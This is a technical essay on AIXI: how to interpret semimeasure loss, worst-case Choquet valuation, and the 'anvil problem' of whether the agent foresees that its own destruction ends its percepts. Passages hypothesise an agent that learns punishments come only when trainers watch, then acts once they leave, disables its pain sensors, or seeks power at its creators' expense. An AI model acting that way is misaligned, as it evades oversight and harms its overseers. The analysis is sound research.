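The mathematics of AIXI is compatible with more than one interpretation of the semimeasure loss. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue in their paper on value under ignorance that it is just as natural to interpret it as a gap in the agent's knowledge. The choice of interpretation matters because it can change which action the agent should take.

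In the "perilous" environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of producing no percept. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if a missing percept ends the stream. But if the missing probability of 1/2 only means that the agent's model makes no prediction, the agent may go on receiving rewards that the model doesn't cover, and 2/3 could be far too low.

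### A world that stops or a predictor that fails

If the missing probability is interpreted as a chance of death, each of AIXI's candidate programs is a complete account of the percepts the agent will get. A program that prints 1,000 percepts and then nothing describes a world in which the percepts stop after step 1,000. The probability the agent assigns to that program counts toward its probability of dying at that point.

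Martin and colleagues also draw support from their equivalence theorem, which matches the missing probability to a death-state with a reward of zero. The two definitions of death lead to the same behavior, and they take this as a sign that both capture something general about death. This support is limited because the agreement depends on setting the death-reward to zero. The theorem also doesn't show that AIXI assigns its missing probability to events that would destroy it.

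On the ignorance reading, a program that stops printing is a defective predictor. A weather model that runs for ten days gives no forecast for the eleventh, but that is not evidence that the weather will end. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's mixture of programs as a practical way to combine many predictions that can work well even if none of the programs is true. The semimeasure loss then measures how much of the mixture has stopped contributing predictions.

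The way AIXI weights programs gives some reason to doubt that the missing probability is a chance of death. AIXI gives short programs the most weight, and a short program can only stop at a point that is easy to describe, such as after 1,000 percepts or the first time the camera shows a red light. Some of these points might coincide with a robot's destruction, but many would have nothing to do with danger.

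Learning works the same way under both readings. If a program stops and another percept arrives, the program has failed and AIXI drops it. The ignorance reading makes the earlier result that AIXI's loss goes to zero as AIXI survives less strange, because the failed predictors drop out and the remaining ones cover more of what comes next. The readings differ in how the agent should treat the missing probability when it calculates the value of an action.

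### Sets of probabilities

An agent that doesn't know how to fill the gap can keep a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines credal sets as closed, meaning that they include their boundary, and convex, meaning that they include every weighted average of their members. Such a set represents Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that no single distribution can express.

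In the earlier semimeasure example, the symbol after a 1 was 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.4, which left 0.2 missing. On the death reading, the sequence ends there with probability 0.2. On the ignorance reading, the sequence continues, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

Wyeth and Hutter turn a semimeasure ν into a credal set called its core:

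Core(ν) = all probability measures p such that p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

An event A is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the first reward is 2. Its guaranteed probability under ν is ν(A), the total probability of the histories that go on forever inside A and those that stop at a point from which every possible continuation is in A. A measure in the core must give each event A at least probability ν(A), but it can distribute the missing probability over the possible continuations in any way.

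One of the paper's examples is a sequence that stops before its first symbol with probability 1/2 and otherwise consists of endless fair coin tosses. The events "the first symbol is 1" and "the first symbol is 0" each have a guaranteed probability of 1/4. But every infinite sequence begins with one or the other, so "the first symbol is 0 or 1" has a guaranteed probability of 1. Guaranteed probabilities therefore don't add up the way ordinary ones do. In the core, the probability of starting with 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4.

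### The Choquet integral

Each distribution in a credal set gives a policy a different expected return, so the agent needs a rule for reducing them to one number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, who introduced it in 1954. If f is the return and is never negative, the integral is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity.

For every threshold b, one takes the guaranteed probability that the return is at least b. The integral is the area under the resulting curve. With ordinary probabilities this is simply the expected return. (For returns that can be negative, the definition adds the integral of ν(f ≥ b) − 1 over all b below 0.)

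In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Suppose an agent there always takes action 2. If the predictions stop on the first step, the agent is guaranteed a reward of at least 1 on every step, for a return of at least 1. If they stop on the second step, it has already collected 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the remaining steps guarantee another 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If they stop on the third, the guaranteed return is 1.75.

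A return of 1 is therefore certain. The guaranteed probability of a return above 1 and up to 1.5 is 1/2, for one above 1.5 and up to 1.75 it is 1/4, and so on. The area under the curve is

1 + (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/4) + (1/8 × 1/8) + … = 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter give the values 1 and 2/3 for this environment and note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than 2/3. The value 4/3 and the others derived below are calculated from their definition.

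The guaranteed returns in this calculation come from the worst possible continuation of each history that stops. Lemma 12 states this in general for returns that are never negative. One gives each finite history x the score

f(x) = the greatest lower bound of f over all infinite continuations of x,

and then takes an ordinary expected value over finite and infinite histories. The result equals the Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter also cite a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler which implies that, for bounded returns, the integral is the lowest expected return that any measure in the core allows. An agent that maximises it follows a max-min rule, meaning it picks the policy whose worst case is best.

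The worst continuation needn't follow the environment's usual rules. Action 2 always gives a reward of 2 when a percept arrives, but the calculation assumes a reward of 1 after the predictions stop. The environment makes no predictions there, so the continuation can include any reward the theory allows.

### Why zero makes the readings agree

By Theorem 11, the Choquet integral gives the same result as the death reading if the possible rewards are a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The integral then equals the recursive value function, which credits the agent with the rewards it collects before its stream stops.

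Under the worst-case rule, if 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation of a history gives a reward of 0 on every later step. Its return is therefore the sum of the rewards collected so far, which is also what the agent gets if it dies. Wyeth and Hutter say that the two values are equal "almost coincidentally". On the death reading, the agent gets no more rewards because it no longer exists, and on the lack-of-knowledge reading, because the calculation assumes the worst.

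Theorem 11 only requires 0 to be a possible reward; the environment never has to give it. If a designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards for the perilous environment and changes nothing else, the worst-case value of always taking action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent switches to action 1.

More generally, let m be the lowest reward on the list. The predictions stop on step k with probability 2^(−k), and the weights from that step onwards add up to 2^(−(k−1)). The expected weight of the steps after a stop is therefore

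1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + … = 2/3.

Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 from the rewards the environment predicts, plus 2m/3 from the rest. It beats always taking action 1 when m is above 1/2. Under the worst-case rule, the list of possible rewards can determine whether the agent takes the risky action.

### How a reward shift affects each rule

The table compares the rules under the original rewards and after subtracting 3 from every reward. After the subtraction, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1, and the lowest possible reward also falls by 3.

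| Rule for the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Action 1 after shift | Action 2 after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream ends (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst continuation, lowest reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Worst continuation, lowest reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the missing probability is read as a chance of death, the shift makes the agent switch from action 1 to action 2, because every step now brings a penalty and action 2 can end the penalties. Under the worst-case rule or normalisation, the shift doesn't change the agent's preference, because both distribute all the probability over endless histories and the shift changes the return of every endless history by the same amount, 3 here.

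Martin and colleagues' result about agents that seek certain death doesn't carry over to the worst-case rule. If all rewards are between −1 and 0, treating the missing probability as death gives an action with a loss of 1 a value of 0, the highest possible. The worst-case rule instead assumes a reward of −1 on every later step, which gives that action the lowest possible value. An agent using this rule never prefers an action with a loss of 1 to another action, whatever the reward scale.

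The iterative value function also makes the agent switch, but it does so because it counts only histories that never end. An agent that always takes action 2 survives m steps with probability 2^(−m), which approaches 0 as m grows, so this policy's value is 0 with either set of rewards.

Leike and Hutter describe the iterative rule as conditioning on surviving forever, but it doesn't rescale the probabilities as ordinary conditioning would. Dividing the total by the probability of surviving m steps would make always taking action 2 worth 2 rather than 0. Leike and Hutter explain that the rule came from adapting minimax search, a method for choosing moves in games between two opponents, to environments that involve chance.

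### Filling the gap by normalisation

Normalisation, which Solomonoff proposed, also turns a risky environment into its safe twin. In the perilous environment, the only percept that can follow action 2 has a reward of 2. Normalisation raises its probability from 1/2 to 1, so always taking action 2 is worth 2. This happens to be the highest expected return in the core, because no continuation could give a reward above 2 per step, whereas the worst-case rule uses the lowest.

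This is a good choice if the missing half is a defect of the model and the stream continues as before, because the agent gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by playing safe. If the missing half is a chance of death, the agent receives on average one reward before its stream stops, and its expected return is 2/3. Normalisation also can't handle an action with a loss of 1, such as the jump off the cliff, because there is no probability left to rescale.

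Some evidence suggests that normalisation improves prediction. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proves that Solomonoff's normalised predictor eventually learns any computable pattern within a sequence, even if the rest of the sequence follows no computable rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might copy the bit before it while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The predictor will eventually get all the even bits right, though the theorem does not cover the odd ones. The unnormalised predictor can fail to learn patterns this simple.

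This supports the ignorance reading, because in such a sequence none of the predictor's hypotheses needs to be true and the missing probability is better used elsewhere. But the theorem assumes an infinite sequence, in which another bit always comes, so it can't show that an agent should ignore missing probability when its stream might stop. The pattern must also come from a rule that always gives an answer, even if the answer is that it makes no prediction for the next bit. The proof doesn't work for rules that may run forever without answering.

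Another difficulty is that one can normalise in several ways. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. The first predicts a green light with probability 0.8 and a red light with probability 0.2. The second gives each light a probability of 0.1 and leaves the other 0.8 unassigned. The mixture assigns 0.45 to green and 0.15 to red, so normalising it gives green a probability of 0.75. If the agent normalises each hypothesis first, the second gives each light a probability of 0.5, and the mixture gives green a probability of 0.65.

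The agent also learns differently under the two methods. After a green light, the unnormalised hypotheses have odds of 8 to 1 (0.8 to 0.1) in favor of the first. If the agent had normalised each hypothesis beforehand, the odds would be 8 to 5 (0.8 to 0.5). Without normalisation, silence is treated as a failure that counts against a hypothesis, and normalising removes this penalty.

### Scoring histories that stop

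These choices are harder to avoid when the agent's goal isn't a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so they want a version whose goals a designer can specify more directly. Their generalised agent maximises the expected value of a utility function over whole histories.

The designer has to score every history that stops if the missing probability is read as a chance of death. Under the worst-case rule, the designer only has to score infinite histories, because each finite history gets the score of its worst continuation. An agent that values knowledge, for instance, would score a history that stops as though it continued in the least informative way. It would have no reason to stop its percepts to escape negative scores.

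The death reading gives the designer more freedom to score a stop higher or lower than the worst continuation. In the perilous environment, stopping on the first step scores 0 on the death reading, while the worst continuation scores 1. Wyeth and Hutter therefore conclude that the Choquet integral can't represent every goal that the death reading permits.

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t the first time it takes action 1, at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever receives none.

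A bonus for stopping can create the same problem. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and can end its stream at any step. Its designer adds a fixed bonus of 2 to any history that stops. Stopping after T rewards is then worth 3 − 2^(−T), so waiting another step is always better, but an agent that never stops gets only 1.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that far enough along any infinite history, every way of continuing or stopping must have nearly the same utility. The fixed bonus violates this condition because stopping adds 2 no matter how late it happens. If the bonus shrank with the same weights as the rewards, stopping after T rewards would be worth 1 + 2^(−T), so the agent would do best to stop at once.

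### Which values can be approximated?

The worst-case rule has a practical advantage over many ways of scoring an end. Wyeth and Hutter prove in Theorem 16 that if the environment and the utility of infinite histories are both lower semicomputable, so is the best worst-case value any policy can achieve. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it and never decrease.

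The difference comes from programs that haven't printed yet. Suppose a candidate program has printed nothing for a long time, and nobody can tell whether it will print anything more. A worst-case estimate starts by assuming the worst possible percepts. If the program later prints something, an actual percept replaces an assumed one, and the estimate rises or stays the same.

If the missing probability is read as a chance of death and rewards can be negative, an estimate that treats the silent program as finished assigns 0 to its future. If the program later prints a percept with a reward of −0.5, the estimate has to fall. When all rewards are zero or negative, an algorithm can still approximate the value from above, but generally not from below. If the designer chooses other scores for stopped histories, a new percept may raise or lower the estimate.

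An agent whose estimates only rise still can't tell which action is best, because the estimate for one action may overtake another's at any time. Normalisation also removes the guarantee that estimates only rise. Leike and Hutter report that Solomonoff's normalised prior is limit computable but not lower semicomputable, so a program's estimates eventually converge to it but may rise and fall before then.

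The iterative value function is even harder to compute. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that even an approximately optimal agent using it has to solve problems that no limit computation can solve. One of Leike and Hutter's proofs uses an action that gives a reward of 1 on each step for as long as a series of searches keeps succeeding. The recursive value function counts the rewards from the successful searches, while the iterative one counts them only if every search in the infinite series succeeds.

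These results can help a theorist choose a rule, but they don't settle what the missing probability means. By Lemma 12, someone who accepts the death reading can get exactly the worst-case values by giving each stopped history the score of its worst continuation. The same agent then fits both readings, and the same computability results apply.

### Doubts about both readings

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note accompanying their paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation. Martin and colleagues show that the loss can represent any pattern of risk, but a theory that uses it may still assign risk to the wrong events.

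Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that ignorance justifies pessimism. If an agent doesn't know what follows a stop, it could just as well use the best distribution in the core as the worst, or some average of the two. With rewards of 1 and 2, always taking action 2 has a best-case value of 2 and a worst-case value of 4/3, and nothing in the core favors either value. They suggest that theorists might instead look for a philosophically justified form of normalisation.

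A partial case for pessimism is that an agent can't plan for events its model doesn't cover, so the outcome will probably be worse than what it could achieve by planning, unless someone else is looking after its interests. This is a reason to expect ordinary results after the percepts stop instead of the best ones. It doesn't justify giving every later reward the lowest possible value, as the Choquet integral does.

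Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that also uses worst cases, is more flexible than a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* studies a simple setting in which each element of the agent's beliefs combines a probabilistic part with an offset, a separate term in the evaluation. Wyeth thinks the work on semimeasures is probably relevant to this theory but much shallower.

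Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. In a note, Wyeth adds that the conference paper lacks complete proofs and advises most readers to wait for a fuller journal version. He regards the results as one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance, and says their implications need further study. The interpretation of AIXI's missing probability as a chance of death would gain support if most of that probability fell on actions that destroy its hardware.

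## Would AIXI foresee that destroying its body ends its percepts?

AIXI always gives some probability to its percepts ending, but nothing in its definition ties that probability to the robot's body. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, claimed that AIXI could never learn the link between the two. In a blog comment, he wrote that it would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", to test some hypothesis in which this brings a reward. In his view, AIXI can't represent the possibility that an outside event could change its own computation. This objection became known as the anvil problem.

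Nobody has proved whether AIXI would drop the anvil on its own computer. Wyeth, in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, judges many criticisms of the model to be "roughly correct but insufficiently formal". In some of AIXI's hypotheses, destroying the robot's computer ends the percepts. The weight of these hypotheses depends on how long their programs are compared with rival programs, and nobody has worked this out. But even if AIXI never expected its percepts to end, it could have a reason to protect its computer if it expected the computer's destruction to end its rewards.

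### An agent that can't model itself exactly

AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than these. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI therefore cannot consider an environment that contains another agent running AIXI. The same problem arises with the robot's own computer. A candidate program can describe the computer's casing, weight and temperature, but none can reproduce exactly what the computer calculates.

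The candidate programs also receive the agent's actions as input, so they don't have to model where the actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI treats its policy as fixed, as if nothing in the environment could overwrite it. When AIXI plans, it assumes it will still choose the best action after every future percept.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the objection as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests giving the robot a scanner that reports the states of its transistors as 0s and 1s, so that AIXI could learn in detail how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings correctly but still not expect damage to its memory chips to corrupt its memories. Its planning formula assumes that it will always act on its whole history.

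Bensinger thinks such an agent would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory after the anvil fell. If it had noticed that grit on the lens blurred its picture, it might expect to see better once the camera was gone. Xia objects that AIXI could learn from experience that its actions have no effect when its motors don't work. Bensinger answers that it might expect to affect the world in some other way, perhaps by lifting heavier objects once its clumsy body was gone.

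Seeing another robot destroyed wouldn't show AIXI that destroying its own body would end its percepts. In the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, the user cromulented pointed out that if one AIXI watches an anvil crush its twin, the watcher's own percepts continue, and the crash is just one of them. AIXItl, a computable variant that limits the length and running time of its candidate programs, has a similar difficulty, because it is larger than any program it considers and so can't fully model a twin either.

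But foreseeing an end doesn't require an exact model of oneself. A candidate program can treat the computer's calculations as partly random and still predict that a crushed computer will receive no more images. Similarly, another commenter, Cyan, couldn't grasp what it is like not to exist but knew that a dead person no longer learns or acts, and thought an AI needed to know only that.

Bensinger answered that even a program that halts doesn't represent a world without the agent, but is more like a prediction that everything, including the agent, comes to an end. Cyan replied that AIXI's hypotheses can model a whole universe, including times when the agent is gone. This difference doesn't change AIXI's choices, because AIXI maximises the rewards in its percepts, and whatever a program simulates after its last printed percept doesn't affect an action's value.

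### Warnings, punishments and pain

Xia first proposes training AIXI to avoid danger without changing its hypotheses. A trainer lowers the reward slightly as the robot lifts an anvil, and rewards it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. Since AIXI is very good at finding patterns, it should recognise a ninth danger after warnings about eight others.

Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn which actions its trainers punish, and these may not be the ones that would destroy it. It would have no reason to fear a danger that the trainers were unlikely to notice. It would also see that punishments come when a trainer's hand is near the button. Once the trainer had left, it could approach the cliff and find that nothing happened. And if the robot tampered with its own memory, it might forget both the tampering and the punishment.

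Small punishments also don't teach AIXI to fear endless zeros. An agent that expects a brief penalty near the edge of a cliff might still jump if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. Xia suggests making the penalties grow steeply towards the edge. If they grew without limit, tiny probabilities of enormous punishment might control AIXI's choices. Bensinger thinks a bounded penalty would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that fear of it might then dominate AIXI's behavior.

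A smaller penalty can be enough if AIXI doesn't expect much from the jump. Suppose it earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9, for a total value of 10, and is certain it will survive. It assigns a 1% chance to the jump leading to a reward of 5 per step, worth 50, and otherwise expects to keep earning 1 per step. The expected gain from jumping is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so a single expected penalty above 0.4 prevents the jump. If AIXI thought the chance was 50%, the penalty would have to exceed 20. Bensinger's concern is therefore most serious when AIXI has some reason to expect a large reward.

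Pain sensors would give such penalties without a trainer. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth suggests that evolution patched this kind of problem in humans through pain, though not very thoroughly. Sensors in AIXI's casing could lower its reward whenever they registered heat or pressure, and AIXI would learn which situations triggered them, so the designer wouldn't have to explain to it what its body is.

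Peterdjones, a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, argued that pain is enough to keep most people from suicidally stupid acts. Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop them from texting while driving or drinking too much, and that people also rely on abstract reasoning about death. But people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know what death is. This suggests that human caution doesn't come from reasoning alone, so human caution is only weak evidence that a reasoning agent without pain would protect itself.

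Pain works best for damage that builds up gradually or that the agent has survived before. A robot that has burned its hand can learn to avoid fires. But a robot can't learn from an anvil that instantly crushes its computer, so it would have to generalise from lesser blows. The robot might also disconnect its pain sensors and conclude that the danger had gone, as it did when the trainer left.

### Attempts to build death into the hypotheses

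Xia also proposes several changes to what AIXI can believe or care about. The simplest uses a finite horizon, so that AIXI ignores all rewards after a certain step. Xia argues that this is as good as death, but Bensinger points out that the designer fixes the horizon in advance. If the horizon is at step 1,000 and an anvil could crush the computer at step 400, AIXI would still count the rewards it expected on the remaining 600 steps.

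Another proposal is to delete every hypothesis in which reward stays above its minimum after a percept that signals imminent death, then rescale the probabilities of the rest. Bensinger replies that nobody can write down all the percepts that might come just before a robot's destruction. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, and picking out the dangerous ones would already require a general method for recognising danger.

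Xia next suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell. If it remembered terrible experiences from before it had a body, it might expect them to return once its body was gone. It would then avoid destruction much like an agent that feared death. Bensinger replies that this false belief could distort AIXI's other beliefs in ways that are hard to foresee. AIXI might also work out that the hell was a room its designers had built, and that losing its body wouldn't send it back there. The plan works only if AIXI is too afraid to test the belief but otherwise reasons normally.

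A more direct repair is to give AIXI a symbol for death. Its percepts normally consist of 0s and 1s, so Xia adds a 2 and removes every hypothesis in which anything but another 2 follows a 2. Alternatively, the designer could add programs that halt. Bensinger objects that a program with a special rule for dying is longer than one without it. If AIXI has only ever received 0s and 1s, the shortest program that fits its history will keep printing 0s and 1s.

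Finally, Xia suggests that AIXI might not need a special symbol. Someone who sees the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well predict 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and perhaps AIXI could predict an endless run of zeros after a fatal accident in the same way. Bensinger accepts the arithmetic example, but argues that a robot's history before it reaches a cliff will be a complicated record of good and bad steps rather than a countdown. In that record, every earlier run of 0s eventually gave way to a 1 and every punishment stopped. He compares the robot to a person who has had a series of painful accidents with a toaster but doesn't conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

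These replies show that the repairs fail as Xia states them, but the dialogue starts by misdescribing AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth noted in a later comment that standard AIXI already considers histories that stop, and that an ending can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. Adding halting programs is therefore unnecessary. Bensinger's argument about the length of such programs still stands. He accepted in the comments that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death.

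### Can a dualist look after itself?

Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to Wyeth's account of his view in the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI would see its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hands holding a pen. It would gradually form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. But the anvil would crush that part, so AIXI might learn a great deal about its hands without learning what would happen if it lost its computer.

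According to Wyeth, Hutter also argues that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. A commenter called V_V observed that religious people generally wear helmets where heavy things might fall and go to hospital when they are ill, so believing in life after death evidently doesn't have to make someone reckless.

But pain, parental supervision, and many religions' bans on suicide also protected people. Cyan remarked that without such supervision his or her children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake. So dualists can still protect themselves when something else discourages injury, but we can infer little from this about an agent that has only its rewards and a prior over programs.

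Wyeth is more cautious than Hutter. He has commented that an ended stream counts as zero reward forever, but that it is unclear whether AIXI would expect the destruction of its body to end the stream. He thinks it would under some conditions, which depend on what AIXI's candidate programs predict about a broken computer.

### Which programs stop when the computer does?

Suppose a candidate program simulates the test hall, including the robot. The program also needs a rule for extracting the robot's percepts from the simulation. The rule might be to run the simulation until the robot's computer next receives a camera picture and a reward, then print both. If someone switches the computer off for the night, the program's next output is the first percept of the following morning. If an anvil crushes the computer beyond repair, the program simulates the hall forever without printing anything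 more.

This program contains no special instruction for death. The stream ends because the rule that produced the earlier percepts yields no more. Bensinger's objection that an ending needs an extra rule therefore doesn't apply to this program, though it may still be longer than competing programs.

A second program could use the same simulation but read the voltages at a fixed place in the computer's circuits. After the crash, it would print whatever voltages remained there, perhaps a blank picture and a reward of zero. A third could read the signals in the cables that run from the camera and reward receiver. If an anvil crushed the computer but left the cables intact, this program would predict that the robot would keep seeing the hall and receiving rewards.

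Bensinger argues that AIXI has a completely rigid rule for connecting its experiences to the world, since a percept is whatever a candidate program prints. He wants an agent that can consider different hypotheses about which physical states correspond to its experiences. AIXI can do some of this, because each program can contain its own extraction rule. But it judges these rules only by their length and the percepts they produce, so it doesn't specifically favor the one that reads the computer running the agent.

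### A difference of a few bits

If two deterministic programs both fit the robot's history, their relative weight depends only on their lengths, and a program that is 10 bits shorter is again favored by 1,024 to 1. Many programs predict that the anvil will end the percept stream and many predict that the stream will continue, so the full calculation adds up the weights for each prediction, but the shortest programs contribute most.

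Bensinger argues that for every program that correctly treats the agent's thinking as a physical process, a simpler one will match it on past percepts but falsely predict that percepts continue after the agent is destroyed. Cyan had the opposite intuition. Once AIXI has learned that falling anvils crush other machines, a program that predicts something different for AIXI's own computer would need extra bits to treat that computer as an exception.

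Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every useful program already treats that part of the universe as special, because it must specify where the agent's percepts come from and where its actions go. Cyan agreed that programs need this information but thought it was compatible with ordinary physics, unlike survival after the crash.

The two sides disagree because the programs with the simulated hall can extract percepts in different ways. If the shortest extraction rule refers to the working computer, the stream ends when the computer stops working, and predicting survival takes extra code. If the shortest rule refers to a cable, the program predicts survival without extra code, because the signals in the cable continue. Cyan is right in both cases that physics applies equally to all machines, but this doesn't determine which physical signals the program prints.

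The answer may also depend on which universal computer AIXI's designer chooses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that program length is defined relative to that computer, so a rule that takes 20 bits on one may take 30 on another. With enough experience, AIXI can overcome such a difference when the competing programs predict different percepts, but not when they differ only about an accident that hasn't happened.

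### What could the robot learn before the accident?

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict perfectly only for the actions it takes. Its belief about the anvil concerns an action it hasn't taken, so it may stay wrong, like its belief about the cliff. But less drastic experiences can eliminate some of the programs that predict survival.

Switching the computer off and on again is one such experience. Suppose the camera runs all night while the computer is off. A program that prints every picture in the camera's cable predicts thousands of night-time pictures that the robot never receives. A program that reads fixed voltages at every step predicts thousands of blanks. Both fail, while the program that waits for the computer to run again correctly predicts the morning picture.

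After outages of two minutes, eight hours and three days, a rule such as "skip eight hours" would fail, but "wait until the computer runs again" would still fit. If nobody can repair the computer, this second rule produces no more percepts. Armok_GoB, a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, similarly proposed that AIXI could learn that when the voltage to its hardware breaks, time skips forward until the voltage returns. AIXI would then expect that destroying its computer would leave it no further chance to affect the world until the universe ended.

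This argument has limits. A rival program that waits during ordinary outages but switches to the cable if the computer is destroyed would fit the same history, though it would need extra code for the switch. Outages also rule out the simple hypothesis that losing power ends the stream, so the robot may become less averse to being switched off. And if a technician had once replaced the computer and copied its memory, the shortest rule might lead AIXI to expect another replacement after the anvil fell. Its confidence would then depend on how likely someone was to replace the computer again.

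A robot could also learn from losing part of itself. In itaibn0's example, one AIXI controls several machines in different places, which share all their data. When someone destroys a machine, AIXI receives blanks from that place and can no longer act there. Suppose each of ten machines earns a reward of 0.1 per step. After three are destroyed, the total reward per step has fallen from 1 to 0.7. A short rule that fits these results is that the total equals 0.1 times the number of working machines, which gives zero when none is left.

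This history resembles the countdown in Xia's example. AIXI would predict blank percepts with no reward, although it might never predict that the percepts would stop. Another commenter, lmm, asked how AIXI would go from expecting blanks to caring about them. It would care only if losing machines reduced its reward. If a trainer gave the full reward regardless of how many machines were working, AIXI would have no reason to protect any of them, and itaibn0 argued that a better reasoner with the same goals wouldn't protect them either.

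Twins can provide the same kind of evidence if they share more than a view of each other. A commenter called matheist imagined several AIXItl agents in a room with mirrors, each able to read the others' observations and rewards through a cable. An anvil falls on one of them, and the rest then read only garbage from it. They might infer that whatever computes their percepts works like the machine they have just seen crushed. This evidence rules out programs in which anvils leave machines unharmed, but not programs that make an exception for the watcher's own machine. Cromulented's objection therefore still stands, though the exception requires a longer description in matheist's arrangement.

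In another example from the thread, dankane imagined AIXI finding a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs matched AIXI's own actions. AIXI could make a harmless change to BRAIN and see whether the effects of its actions changed. Bensinger replied that AIXI would always regard BRAIN as a useful tool, and would be less careful with a tool than with something it took to be itself. dankane answered that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence on its percepts if it destroyed BRAIN, which seems reason enough to be careful. A harder problem is whether such experiments could teach AIXI that its choices themselves depend on BRAIN. Some modified versions of AIXI are attempts to solve it.

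### Which mistakes would change its behavior?

AIXI can be wrong about what follows the anvil and still make the right choice. The table compares four expectations for an agent with γ = 0.9 that receives either 1 or −1 on every step of its ordinary life. Leaving the anvil alone is therefore worth 10 or −10.

| Expectation after the anvil falls | Value if life brings 1 per step | Value if life brings −1 per step |
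|---|---|---|
| The percepts end | 0 | 0 |
| Blank pictures and a reward of 0 forever | 0 | 0 |
| Blank pictures, with the same rewards as before | 10 | −10 |
| Life goes on as before | 10 | −10 |

The first two rows are equal because of a result Martin and colleagues proved about death-states with zero reward. An agent that expects a blank world with no reward is mistaken about its future, but it treats the anvil exactly as it would if it expected its percepts to end. Its mistake would change its behavior only if it expected the rewards to continue.

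That mistake alone doesn't make AIXI drop the anvil. If AIXI is certain that life will go on as before, dropping the anvil doesn't change its expected reward, so it has no preference. If it gives any probability to its percepts ending, it prefers to leave the anvil alone, as long as life brings positive rewards. Yudkowsky's scenario needs a further hypothesis, in which dropping the anvil brings more reward than ordinary life.

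Suppose the earlier 1% chance of a reward of 5 per step applies only if the percepts continue. If they end with probability q, dropping the anvil is worth (1 − q) × 10.4, which exceeds the value of leaving it alone, 10, when q is below about 3.8%. If the program in which the percepts end is 10 bits longer than the one in which they continue, q is about 0.1% and AIXI drops the anvil. If it is four bits longer, q is about 5.9% and AIXI leaves the anvil alone.

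AIXI would also need a reason to expect the anvil to bring a gain rather than a loss. A program in which the anvil lowers all later rewards may be as short as one in which it raises them by the same amount, and the two would then cancel out. Curiosity alone would not supply the reason, because AIXI explores only when what it learns could improve its later choices. The scenario is more plausible if something in the robot's history suggests a gain, such as a noisy part inside the casing that seems to interfere with its work.

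When every reward is negative, an AIXI that foresees the end of its percepts drops the anvil, because doing so ends the penalties. An AIXI that expects the penalties to continue has no reason to drop it, so this mistake would protect the robot until AIXI learned to predict correctly.

These errors are easier to correct for some parts of the body than for others. The robot can cover its lens as often as it likes and learn how much its work suffers. It can then easily predict what would happen if an anvil smashed the camera. The robot will protect the camera if it needs to see to earn its rewards.

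Brief faults in the reward receiver could teach the robot to protect that part too. Each fault might cut the robot's reward to zero for a few steps, and a permanent fault would look like the same loss continuing indefinitely.

The computer is different because the robot never receives a percept while its computer is broken. Experience with the camera may even mislead the robot. After a thousand covered lenses, knocks and faulty cables, all its experience fits a short rule that damage changes its percepts but never stops them. If the robot applied this rule to its computer, it might expect damage there to leave it with a black picture and its usual rewards. A designer who saw the robot shield its camera from a falling anvil would therefore learn little about whether it would shield its computer.

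## Can an agent learn that its choices depend on its body?

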